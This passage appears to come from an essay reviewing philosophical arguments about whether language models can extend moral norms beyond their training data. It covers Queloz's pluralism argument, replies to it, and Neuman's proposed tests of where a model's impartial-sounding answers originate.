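Each of these answers assumes that a model could apply the chosen norms to cases its corpus doesn't cover. Queloz argues that this is harder with norms than with facts. He begins with a 2024 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that all true things are connected in a web and lies don't fit into it. If so, a model could in principle use the truths it has learned to infer missing ones and detect errors.

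Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single x. Someone who knows that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row can infer that it isn't in the right-hand column. If a corpus left out that conclusion, a model could recover it from the other facts. Likewise, anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris.

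If pluralists are right, truths about values don't support one another so tightly. Suppose a woman learns that her brother lends money illegally to neighbours who can't borrow elsewhere, and the police ask her about it. Loyalty gives her a reason to keep quiet, and honesty gives her a reason to tell them. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, and a sensible person gives it up. But both of her reasons can be sound, and she may regret not acting on the other one whichever she chooses. Knowing how other people chose between loyalty and honesty wouldn't settle her case, because how much each matters depends on the situation. A model therefore couldn't fill this gap the way it could fill the gap in the grid.

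Queloz presents this as a matter of degree. The less that truths about values form a system, the less a model can rely on one, though he allows that developers may find other ways for models to go beyond their training data. He doesn't think representing the conflicts openly is enough. Kaleido, a model built for this purpose, lists the values that bear on a situation, such as honesty and a friend's well-being in the case of a white lie, and scores the relevance of each. But GPT-4 wrote its training data, so a high score means roughly that GPT-4 would probably have mentioned the value. The score doesn't measure how much the value matters to the person who has to act. Queloz argues that she has to decide that herself, even if an adviser has told her everything relevant.

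Queloz's premise that some values conflict irreducibly is open to dispute. Utilitarians hold that there is only one basic value, welfare, so every apparent conflict is a question about how to produce more of it. Regret is weaker evidence against them than he suggests. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients will regret the death of the patient she can't treat, even though the only value at stake is saving life. Her regret shows that something of value was lost, which a utilitarian can accept.

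Even if pluralists are right about the major conflicts, morality has a lot of local order. If it is wrong to charge a starving family 20 percent on a loan, it is presumably wrong to charge them 40 percent. If two loans are alike in every other respect, either both are just or neither is. A model could fill many small gaps with inferences like these, so Queloz's argument applies best to cases where several values conflict.

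A model can also predict people's judgments even if moral truths form no system, because what people judge is a matter of fact. GPT-4.5 predicted judgments of everyday behaviour well in Strimling and colleagues' test. This doesn't refute Queloz, who is concerned with what is true about values. But a developer who only wants a model to reflect a community's norms needs regular patterns in that community's judgments, and those can exist even if the judgments are inconsistent or wrong.

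*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies to Queloz that the fault lies in the design of current AI systems, not in the subject of ethics. It describes these systems as able to reproduce and interpolate what they have learned, but poor at systematically recombining it in any field. If so, they should miss inferences about geography as well as loyalty, and the contrast between facts and norms matters less in practice. Queloz says it is contested whether current models can infer truths missing from their training data. His main argument doesn't depend on the answer, because where values are unconnected, even a perfect reasoner would have nothing to infer from.

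### Where an impartial answer comes from

Suppose an assistant recommends a cap on interest because it would protect the poorest borrowers. Neuman distinguishes four processes that could produce an impartial-sounding answer like this:

- The model may reason as Rawls proposed, ignoring who people are and giving priority to the worst off.
- It may average its corpus and produce a compromise among the positions found there.
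- It may repeat the dominant discourse, meaning the norms of educated, professional, English-language institutions such as universities, courts and newspapers.
- Post-training may have imposed a universalist style by rewarding talk of fairness, inclusion and avoiding harm.

The answer could be worded the same way in all four cases, but the reasons for trusting it would differ. Neuman is interested in whether a model could offer a "view from everywhere". Rawls tried to reach impartiality by removing people's identities, while a model has learned from descriptions of many identities and has no wealth or social position of its own to protect. There would be much less reason to hope for such a view if the answer came from one profession's writing or from a developer's choice of examples.

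Neuman suggests testing whether a model responds to circumstances or to labels by describing an imaginary society of Orins, Belans and Taves, with a population, an income and a level of risk for each group. A researcher could say that the Orins are a tenth of the population and deep in debt, and ask whether to cap interest. The researcher would then substitute familiar groups, such as Christians and Muslims, and keep the numbers the same. If the decision changed, the labels must have affected it. In another version, the historically dominant group is now the poorest. A model that reasoned as Rawls proposed would protect that group, but one that had learned conventional sympathies might keep favouring the group that writers usually describe as disadvantaged.

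Other tests vary the information in the prompt about the model's own place in the society. The model might be rich or poor, have an equal chance of being anyone, or have no information about its place. In the example with 100 people, an equal chance of being anyone could favour free lending, while Rawls's rule favours the cap. A model that recommended the cap in every version might be responding more to the word "fairness" than to the choice it faced.

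Comparing a base model with its later versions could show whether post-training is responsible for a model's concern for the worst off. If that concern is already strong in the base model, it probably comes from the corpus. If it appears only after training on ratings, and the answers become less varied at the same time, post-training probably imposed it.

These comparisons don't easily separate corpus averaging from dominant discourse, because both come from pretraining. An open corpus would help. If sermons and forum posts against moneylending outnumbered the newspaper articles and legal texts that accept it, averaging would move the model's answer towards opposition, while dominant discourse would move it towards acceptance. Prediction training rewards a model for matching the spread of positions in its corpus, not for finding a compromise between them. Averaging in Neuman's sense would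 therefore be a poor explanation if a base model gave the same moderate answer every time on a subject that divided its corpus.

Neuman proposes these experiments but doesn't report any results. He would limit models to an advisory role whatever the experiments showed, because people have political standing as well as opinions. He argues that a government with a duty to consult a community can't fulfil that duty by asking a model what the community's members would say.
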